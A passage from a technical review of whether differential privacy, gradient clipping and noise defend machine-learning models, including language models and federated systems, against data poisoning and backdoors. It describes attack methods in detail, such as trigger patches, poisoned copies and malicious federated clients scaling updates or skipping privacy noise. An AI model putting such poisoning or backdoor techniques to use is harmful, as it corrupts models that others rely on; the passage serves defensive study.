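*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, attributes the protection to the privacy guarantee, because if predictions cannot depend too much on any one training example, poisoned examples cannot have a disproportionate effect. The certificates in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* rest on the same idea. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) makes the best theoretical case for it by proving that private algorithms that succeed with high enough probability automatically tolerate a share of corrupted data. This follows from group privacy, since a private algorithm with δ = 0 that fails with probability β on clean data fails with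 probability at most e^(kε)β after an attacker corrupts k records, which is still small if β is far below e^(−kε).

This works for some statistical problems, such as estimating an average, but not for neural networks. With 500 poisoned images and ε = 1, β would have to be below e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), and nobody could show that for a trained classifier.

The rival explanation is that private algorithms resist poisoning because their designers build them from robust parts. An algorithm needs less noise to become private if no single record can change its output much. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) proves a version of this for well-behaved estimation problems by showing how to turn a good robust method into a good private one. In DP-SGD the robust part is clipping, which for linear regression amounts to using the outlier-resistant Huber loss.

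### What poisoned gradients look like

Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD as a defence without calculating ε. They wanted to reshape the gradients, and many of their settings gave no meaningful privacy. They first compared poisoned and clean gradients on Fashion-MNIST by the ratio of their lengths and by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

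Hong and colleagues made some poisoned images that contradicted the clean data by laying a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and keeping the label "dress". The gradients of these images were longer than clean gradients throughout training and pointed against them. The gap in length was larger when the network had already trained on clean data, because its clean gradients had become short by then.

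The results were different for images with a trigger. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the top left corner of 1% of the training images, labelled them "coat" and continued training a finished network. At first, the gradients from these images also differed sharply from the clean ones. The difference faded as the network learned the square. By the end, both the length ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero, meaning that the poisoned gradients were short and roughly perpendicular to the clean ones. The network could therefore learn the trigger without unlearning anything else.

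Clipping has a limited effect on a shared trigger because it shortens only long gradients, and the trigger's gradients are long only until the network learns the trigger. Clipping can slow this early learning, but if the network learns the trigger anyway, clipping barely changes its gradients after that.

### One poisoned example or several

For their main tests, Hong and colleagues used an attack with no trigger. To make the model misclassify one particular test example, the target, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled training example so that the model represents it much like the target. The attacker knows the model's parameters and adds the poisoned example when the owner retrains the model. Hong and colleagues tried up to 100 poisoned examples per target, one at a time, and counted the attack as successful if any of them caused the misclassification.

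Clipping alone greatly reduced the success of these attacks. On Purchase-100, with logistic regression, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a norm of 1 reduced the success rate to 1.33%. On CIFAR-10, a norm of 0.1 cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise there, with a multiplier of 0.4, reduced the loss of accuracy to 15% and left the success rate almost the same, at 21.21%.

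When the attacker could use several poisoned examples at once, clipping no longer stopped the attack. On Purchase-100, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm. Tighter clipping did make the attack harder, raising the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 at a norm of 8 to 5.43 at a norm of 0.1. Strong noise cut the success rate to 7% for logistic regression and to zero for a small neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, respectively. Because these models had failed to learn much of anything, the result is poor evidence that noise acts on poison in particular.

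Clipping can even make repeated poison more harmful. In another test, the attacker tried to lower a model's overall accuracy by adding 4,320 poisoned images to 10,800 clean ones. When the poison was ordinary images with flipped labels, a clipping norm of 4 reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise brought no further benefit. A stronger attack used thousands of copies of three images, and there a clipping norm of 2 increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues found that the model fitted the repeated images first and then barely adjusted to the clean ones.

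Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on clean data with DP-SGD's clipping and noise, then retrained it on poisoned data by an ordinary method. The single-example attack succeeded 16.67% of the time, against 46.58% for a model that had never had private training. None of the three explanations fits this result well, because no clipping, noise or privacy guarantee applied to the poison itself. The first stage must have made the model harder to attack. Hong and colleagues suggest that it had become more confident about examples near the target, and that the attacker then had to overcome this confidence.

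Later writers drew different conclusions from this work. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* credits clipping with limiting the length of poisoned gradients and noise with reducing their difference in direction from clean ones. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced the gradient matching attack, calls noise the key factor, and so varied only the noise in its own test. It also clipped the gradient of each whole batch instead of each example's gradient. Hong and colleagues' results don't fully support either reading, because clipping provided most of the protection against one poisoned example, while noise mattered more against several.

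### The same defence against a trigger

*HaS-Nets* (2020) tested Hong and colleagues' defence on trigger backdoors. An ordinary backdoor succeeded only 10% to 20% of the time. When the attack used softer labels, which favour the attacker's class less strongly and so produce smaller gradients, its success rate rose to 63%. This is good evidence that much of the defence's effect came from clipping, because smaller gradients are clipped less.

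With stronger noise, the ranking reversed and the softened attack did worse than the ordinary one, because noise hides small gradients more easily than large ones. At a noise level of 1.0, the defence worked when 1% of the data was poisoned, but at 3% the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. An attacker who expects both clipping and noise therefore has to compromise on gradient size, though adding more poisoned examples helps against either.

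### Privacy without clipping

Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested the guarantee on its own. They used logistic regression with objective perturbation, a private method that involves no clipping. It adds a random term to the training objective and then finds the weights w that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;w)+\lambda\|w\|^2+\frac1n\,b^{\top}w ,$$

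where ℓ is the loss on one example, λ sets the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights, and b is a random vector that tends to be longer when ε is smaller. (At some settings the method also increases the penalty.) As ε grows, the random term fades and the method becomes ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from privacy.

The attack was simple. Jagielski and Oprea picked a test example and replaced five training examples with copies of it that had the wrong label. They did this for MNIST's threes and fives and for an artificial dataset of points on a circle. To judge a defence, they defined a vulnerability score:

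$$V=\frac{L(\text{defended, poisoned})-L(\text{ordinary, clean})}{L(\text{ordinary, poisoned})-L(\text{ordinary, clean})},$$

where L is the average loss on the target example. A score of 0 means that the defended model does as well on the target as an ordinary model trained on clean data. A score of 1 means that the defence is no better than none, and a higher score means that it makes things worse.

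They also measured "friendly fire", the damage that a defence does to other examples. It is the probability that the defence raises the loss on an example by more than a chosen amount, here 0.1. The median results were:

| Dataset | ε | Vulnerability | Friendly fire | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 4.32 | 31% | 92.0% |
| Artificial | 1 | 2.00 | 11% | 95.7% |
| Artificial | 2 | 1.16 | 3% | 97.5% |
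| MNIST | 0.5 | 27.28 | 37% | 91.4% |
| MNIST | 1 | 16.52 | 28% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | 2 | 9.23 | 19% | 97.2% |

Every median score was above 1, and stronger privacy made both measures worse. Jagielski and Oprea conclude that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning.

They also found that the easier a target was to poison, the more often private models got it wrong. For each target, they measured how much one poisoned copy raised an ordinary model's loss and how often private models classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on MNIST (with the effect of the poison on a logarithmic scale). This would make sense if poison and privacy both harm examples with little support from the rest of the data, as Feldman's account of rare examples suggests.

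### Why a high score is compatible with group privacy

The vulnerability score combines two kinds of harm. Its numerator is the sum of

$$\underbrace{L(\text{private, clean})-L(\text{ordinary, clean})}_{\text{cost of privacy}}\;+\;\underbrace{L(\text{private, poisoned})-L(\text{private, clean})}_{\text{effect of the poison}} .$$

Group privacy limits only the second part. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on a target is 0.01 when clean and 0.02 when poisoned, while a private model's loss is 0.28 in both cases. The score is (0.28 − 0.01)/(0.02 − 0.01) = 27, although the poison had no effect on the private model. At a loss of 0.28, the private model still gives the correct label a probability of about 76%, so it classifies the target correctly. Scores on MNIST may be so high partly because a few poisoned examples barely affect an ordinary model trained on thousands of images, which makes the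 denominator small.

Jagielski and Oprea say that their results don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models with other private models. They argue that a developer deciding whether to adopt privacy needs to compare a private model with an ordinary one, as they did. They also argue that if the model misclassifies an example, it doesn't matter whether poison or privacy caused the error.

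That is fair for a task with two classes and one target, where any error is the one the attacker wanted, but it is less fair for a backdoor. In a network with ten classes, privacy causes errors across many labels, and most of them don't help an attacker who wants one particular label. An owner who worries about hidden behaviour also needs to know what the poison added, which is the second part of the sum.

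The privacy guarantee was also weak in this test. With five altered records, group privacy lets the probability of an outcome rise by a factor of about 12 at ε = 0.5, 148 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 2. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) proves that, for problems with few dimensions, the best possible error under a privacy budget of ε is essentially the same as when an attacker corrupts 1/ε records. That is two records at ε = 0.5 and fewer than one at ε = 2. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts this with robust methods, which typically tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data.

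Jagielski and Oprea scaled every input to length 1, so no example's loss could have a gradient longer than 1, with or without privacy. This limited each example's influence on the ordinary model, much as clipping would. The experiment therefore mostly shows that adding noise to such a model doesn't help, and is weaker evidence about what happens when a private method imposes the limit for the first time.

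### Clipping without noise

Jagielski and Oprea then trained logistic regression on MNIST with clipping and no noise. Without clipping, accuracy was 95.7%:

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Targets on which clipping helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

Clipping caused little friendly fire, with a median of at most 3% even when they counted increases in loss as small as 0.01. They conclude that clipping probably explains much of DP-SGD's success against poisoning.

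The evidence for this is modest. At the three looser norms, clipping helped on between 9 and 12 of the 20 targets, which is close to chance. Clipping did much better than objective perturbation, but the two experiments used different training methods, and neither combined clipping with noise. The models were also linear, and the attack had no trigger. Jagielski and Oprea acknowledge that Du and colleagues found a benefit from private training in much larger models, and suggest that privacy may affect neural networks differently.

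### Which matters more can change with the dataset

The audits by Jagielski and colleagues varied clipping and noise separately in small neural networks. These are their lower bounds on ε, where a higher number means that the planted examples left a clearer trace, for networks with random starting parameters:

| Dataset and noise | Clipping norm 0.5 | Clipping norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, proven ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
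| Fashion-MNIST, no noise | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Purchase-100, proven ε = 4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Purchase-100, no noise | 1.52 | 4.52 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the clipping norm mattered far more than the noise. On Purchase-100, removing the noise made the trace 5 to 15 times as strong, while the clipping norm made no difference as long as there was noise.

Random starting parameters probably explain why the clipping norm mattered more on Fashion-MNIST than on Purchase-100. A smaller clipping norm shrinks the poison's effect and the noise in equal proportion, but it doesn't shrink the differences between starting points, which can then hide the effect. Training on Purchase-100 used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, so the starting point mattered less. When every Fashion-MNIST network started from the same parameters, the clipping norm had little effect there too. Some of the apparent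 protection from clipping may therefore come from random starts and small training steps.

Other comparisons also give conflicting results. Clipping alone was about as effective as DP-SGD in Du and colleagues' image test, and PATE did well without noise, but on BERT more noise alone sometimes worked better than a combination of noise and clipping. Waheed and colleagues point out that their backdoor in a large language model failed at ε = 1, a meaningful privacy budget, with only 67 poisoned records. But they didn't test clipping by itself, so clipping alone could have produced the same result.

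### A matched comparison on language models

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the kind of comparison that backdoor research lacks. They fine-tuned four language models in three ways: ordinarily, with clipping only (at a norm of 1), and with the same clipping plus enough noise for ε = 5. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes were the same each time. The training data contained email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between 1 and 50 times, and Noor and colleagues tested whether the model would complete them from the preceding text. The table also gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

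| Model | Copies of each secret | Recovered, ordinary | Recovered, clipping only | Recovered, DP-SGD | MNLI, clipping only | MNLI, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

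Clipping alone raised the number of copies needed to recover a secret from two of the models, just as it raised the number of poisoned examples needed in Hong and colleagues' test. It didn't prevent recovery, and 50 copies were enough to recover every secret from the clipped Llama model. Adding noise reduced recovery to zero for every model and every number of copies tested.

The privacy guarantee cannot explain why the attack failed, because at ε = 5 it sets no useful limit for a secret with 50 copies. The results were also the same at ε = 3, 5 and 8. The noise is a more likely cause, but it also damaged ordinary learning. VaultGemma scored 32.4% on MNLI, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Gemma 2 is the most informative case because it kept most of its accuracy and still revealed nothing.

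Work on speech recognition is more favourable to clipping. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) reports that clipping each example's gradient, without adding noise, almost completely removed the memorisation observed. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) notes that models trained this way tend to be as accurate as ordinary ones. All of these studies concern memorised items, so they are better evidence about trigger sets than about shared triggers.

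### How to separate the causes in a deep network

A decisive experiment would apply Noor and colleagues' design to backdoors. Researchers would train the same network on the same poisoned data with clipping only, with noise only, with both, and with neither. They would repeat this for a trigger set and a shared trigger, using from one to several hundred poisoned examples. They would also train clean networks in each of the four ways, to separate the effect of the poison from the harm done by the defence, two effects that Jagielski and Oprea's score combines.

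The comparison would also have to control for how much each network learns. Clipping and noise both slow training, and a network that has learned little will not have learned the backdoor either. Researchers could tune the learning rate separately for each method and compare attack success at equal clean accuracy.

Researchers could test whether the privacy guarantee explains the protection by holding ε fixed and changing the clipping norm, which doesn't enter the calculation of ε. If the attack's success then changes, as it did in Razmi and colleagues' experiments, ε alone doesn't determine the protection. They could also use a private method with no clipping step. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023), Béthune, Masséna and colleagues constrain each layer of a neural network so that its gradients have a known maximum length, then add noise scaled to that maximum. This avoids the bias from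 clipping. If such a network resisted a backdoor as well as one trained with DP-SGD at the same ε and the same clean accuracy, clipping could not be essential. If it resisted much less well, that would support Jagielski and Oprea's explanation for neural networks, where nobody has yet tested it properly.

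## Does differential privacy stop backdoors in federated learning?

Differential privacy can weaken backdoors in federated learning if the server clips the clients' updates and adds the noise. In experiments, this often cut attack success to 10% or less, but it also reduced accuracy. A strict limit on the size of updates alone sometimes worked almost as well, with a smaller loss of accuracy. If clients add the noise themselves, malicious clients can leave it out, which can make the attack stronger than it would be with no defence.

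### What a malicious client controls

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some clients, such as phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the current model.

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker could only choose training examples, and honest software computed the gradients. In federated learning, a malicious client can send any update. If the server averages 100 updates, each normally counts for a hundredth of the result, but a malicious client can cancel this by making its update 100 times as large. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that a single malicious client, selected for a single round, could immediately raise the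 backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, while poisoning that client's data alone failed. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

The server may not be able to look for suspicious updates, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update. Even without secure aggregation, updates from honest clients vary widely because the clients have different data, which can make malicious updates hard to spot.

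Clipping removes the benefit of scaling up a malicious update. If the server limits every update to length S and averages m of them, no client can move the average by more than S/m in one round.

### Protecting a record or a client

Record-level privacy compares training with and without one example, as in earlier sections. Client-level privacy compares training with and without all of one client's data. The usual method works like DP-SGD, but with a client's whole update in place of one example's gradient:

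$$w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac1m\Big(\sum_{i\in U_t}\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_i,S)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2S^2)\Big).$$

Here w_t is the model after round t, U_t is the set of m clients selected for that round, and Δ_i is client i's update.

The same ε therefore means different things at the two levels. A client-level guarantee also protects each record at the same ε or better, but a record-level guarantee protects the client much more weakly. If a client has 100 records, each protected at ε = 3, group privacy gives the whole client only ε = 300, which is no meaningful protection.

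### Who adds the noise?

With central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their sum. Honest clients have to trust the server to do this properly and not to misuse the updates it sees, because the guarantee covers only what others can learn from the resulting models. Since the server does the clipping, it doesn't have to trust clients to limit the size of their own updates.

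With local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so honest clients don't need to trust the server with their unprotected updates. But this limits the influence of malicious clients only if they follow the procedure too.

Who adds the noise and what to protect are separate choices. In the main experiments on federated backdoors, however, central privacy protects whole clients, while under local privacy each client runs DP-SGD to protect its individual records.

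### Weak differential privacy

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested client-level privacy on a next-word prediction model with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Stricter clipping and stronger noise could stop it, but they greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise because it needed unusually large updates.

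Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and treated each person as a client. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by certain people as ones. With no added trigger, the model had to learn an exception for each style of handwriting. The attack became harder as the number of target writers grew from 10 to 50, partly because honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens in the same styles.

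The server selected 30 clients per round. In the main test of defences, one of them was always malicious, which corresponds to about 110 malicious clients in the whole population. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit on update length and kept its updates within it. A limit of 3 stopped most of the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so the limit rarely affected them.

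A limit of 5 didn't stop the attack by itself, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues call this combination "weak" differential privacy. It uses the same steps as client-level differential privacy, but with too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. Their stated goal was to prevent attacks, not to protect privacy. They give the noise as 0.025 per parameter, but call it a variance in one place and σ in another. If it is the standard deviation of noise added to the average, the noise multiplier is about 0.15, because one of the 30 clients can move the average by up to 5/30.

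The attack's success also depended on how often malicious clients took part, and declined when they made up less than 1% of the population. Sun and colleagues warn that their attack may not be the best possible under a size limit.

### Local and central privacy compared

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared these defences with both kinds of formal privacy. Their first set of experiments had one malicious client in every round, for 300 rounds. On EMNIST, they divided the data among 2,400 clients and selected 1% of them per round. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the images "0". On CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients and selected 10 per round, and the attacker labelled red cars as cats. The results were:

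| Defence | EMNIST, attack success | EMNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Size limit of 3 | 7% | about 90% | not reported | not reported |
| Size limit of 5 (EMNIST) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | 37% | about 90% | 26% | little changed |
| Weak privacy | 16% | about 90% | 14% | not reported |
| Local, ε = 3 or 2.5 | 10% | 62% | 10% | 67% |
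| Local, ε = 7.5 or 7 | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Central, ε = 3 or 2.8 | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
| Central, ε = 8 or 6 | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that formal privacy defends against backdoors better than size limits or weak privacy. On EMNIST, it did better than the looser size limit but barely better than the stricter one. Clipping to a limit of 3 left an attack success rate of 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%. Central privacy at ε = 3 lowered the success rate by only one more point and lowered accuracy by another 12 points. Clipping therefore seems to explain much of the protection here, as it did in some experiments without federated learning.

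A formal guarantee also didn't ensure better protection. On both datasets, weak privacy stopped more of the attack than either kind of formal privacy did at its larger ε.

The guarantee also does not explain the good results at ε = 3. If the server selects clients at random, one malicious client per round on EMNIST corresponds to about 100 malicious clients out of 2,400. Group privacy gives no useful bound on the effect of that many clients, yet the attack mostly failed.

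Results were less encouraging on the two text datasets. On Reddit comments, the attacker wanted the model to complete three sentences about London with chosen words. Central privacy at ε = 1.2 cut the success rates from around 80% to between 39% and 50%, and next-word prediction accuracy fell from 19% to 16%. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, central privacy at ε = 2.2 cut attack success from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, barely better than guessing between the two labels.

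### More attackers, and attackers who opt out

In a second set of experiments, Naseri and colleagues increased the number of malicious clients. The defences became less effective but still reduced attack success. The EMNIST experiments used 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. With ten malicious clients, central privacy at ε = 3 cut attack success from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 30, local privacy cut attack success from 97% to 35% and accuracy from 96% to about 70%. With 50, a size limit alone cut attack success from 98% to 47% and kept accuracy at 91%.

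The results for local privacy assume that malicious clients also clip their gradients and add noise. When only the honest clients did so, the backdoor was more successful than with no defence. Naseri and colleagues explain that a client that ignores the procedure has more freedom in choosing its update, so it can influence the combined model more. Accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST with 30 malicious clients.

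Central differential privacy avoids this problem only if the server does the clipping. Naseri and colleagues say it does, but their pseudocode puts the clipping in the clients' part of the program. In a real system, a malicious client could skip that step.

### Do these defences also protect privacy?

Naseri and colleagues also tested whether each defence protected the clients' data. In their membership inference attack, one of four clients tries to identify the others' training examples. The attacker sees the shared model and can send updates designed to reveal more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

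| Defence | Membership attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 82% |
| Size limit | 74% | 81% |
| Weak privacy | 71% | 76% |
| Local, ε = 8.6 | 55% | 68% |
| Central, ε = 5.8 | 52% | 69% |

Limits on update size and weak differential privacy barely reduced the leakage, even though they reduced backdoors considerably, so resistance to a backdoor is not good evidence that a model keeps its training data private. The formal methods protected the data much better, but they reduced accuracy by 13 or 14 points.

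Neither record-level nor client-level privacy worked well against property inference, in which an attacker tries to discover a general fact about another client's data. In this test, the shared model classified faces by gender and the attacker tried to infer race. Record-level privacy doesn't hide a property that many of a client's records share. Client-level privacy should hide it, but with only ten clients, the necessary noise reduced the model's accuracy to 57% at ε = 4.7. At ε = 8.1, accuracy rose to 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

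### Certificates that count clients

In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used client-level privacy to prove that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change a prediction. The defender trains many models and averages their confidence in each class. Let F_A be the average for the most likely class and F_B the average for the runner-up, both after training without malicious clients.

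With δ = 0, group privacy implies that k malicious clients can reduce F_A by a factor of at most e^(kε) and increase F_B by at most the same factor. The prediction is therefore safe as long as e^(−kε)F_A is larger than e^(kε)F_B. Allowing for δ, k must be smaller than

$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

In one experiment, 200 clients trained a model to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029. Accuracy was 97%, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious clients. The formula shows how much this depends on confidence:

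| Average confidence in the two classes | K | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 99% and 1% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.7 | 1 |

Here k counts clients, so a malicious client counts once even if it holds a million poisoned images or sends an update unrelated to any data. This is a major advantage over record-level privacy when an attacker controls a few clients completely. At ε ≈ 0.4, Xie and colleagues certified predictions against about five malicious clients, which they equate to roughly 1,250 poisoned images. Record-level privacy at a similar ε covered only about 12 images.

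The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the poisoned images across many clients. If 12 different clients each held one poisoned image, all 12 would count as malicious, which is more than the client-level certificate covers. Someone who can create many accounts could exploit this.

The guarantee may also cover fewer malicious clients than stated if attackers take over existing clients instead of adding new ones. Xie and colleagues assume that one client can change the sum of the updates by at most the clipping norm. Replacing an honest update with a malicious one can change the sum by up to twice that norm, so each takeover may have to count as two changes.

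Stronger privacy doesn't always produce better certificates. A smaller ε limits each malicious client's influence more, but the extra noise makes the model less confident. In the experiment with zeros and ones, accuracy fell to 89% at ε = 0.42 and 73% at ε = 0.28. Certificates also covered fewer malicious clients when honest clients had very different data, again because the model was less confident. With all ten classes, Xie and colleagues needed a larger ε for reasonable accuracy, so the certificates covered relatively few malicious clients.

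Computing the certificates can also weaken the privacy they rely on. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidence, and each one uses the private data again. By simple addition, 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630. In a smaller test on two classes of CIFAR-10, they trained 70 models at ε = 0.1451, for a total of about 10. The resulting certificates covered up to four malicious clients, but only at 80% statistical confidence, and models at ε = 0.1451 classified only 64% of images correctly.

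### How cautious are the certificates?

Xie and colleagues also attacked models that distinguished aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. Malicious clients trained on images with a trigger and made their updates 100 times as large. The private models had ε = 0.5346:

| Malicious clients, out of 200 | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, median | Accuracy, private | Certified accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
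| None | 88.1% | 87.8% | 86.5% | not applicable |
| 2 | 65.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0% |

The private models resisted ten malicious clients even though the certificates covered none of the models' predictions. Either the proof is very conservative or the attack was far from the strongest possible. Clipping probably explains much of the result, because it cancels the scaling that made the attack damaging under plain averaging.

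Taking the median of the updates for each parameter worked just as well here without any privacy, though it provides no certificate. The private results also benefited from averaging predictions from 100 models. The table gives accuracy instead of attack success rates, so it is better evidence about damage to the model than about hidden behaviour.

### Noise can hide malicious updates

Xie and colleagues suggest combining private training with methods that filter out or outvote suspicious updates. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that privacy noise can also hide malicious updates from such filters. They report that coordinated malicious clients achieved an average attack success rate of 90.3% against six defences.

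This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee. Li and colleagues studied record-level privacy with noise added by the clients, and assumed that compromised clients could ignore the privacy procedure. Honest clients' records are still protected because those clients clip their gradients and add noise. But the guarantee limits the influence of a poisoned record only if the client holding it does the same. It doesn't limit the influence of a client that ignores the procedure, or ensure that a filter can recognise a malicious update.

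When the server adds the noise for client-level privacy, it clips every update, including malicious ones, and there is no client noise to conceal an attack. However, honest clients must then send the server their unprotected updates. Secure aggregation would hide these updates, but the server could no longer clip each one. Clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates were within the size limit. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.
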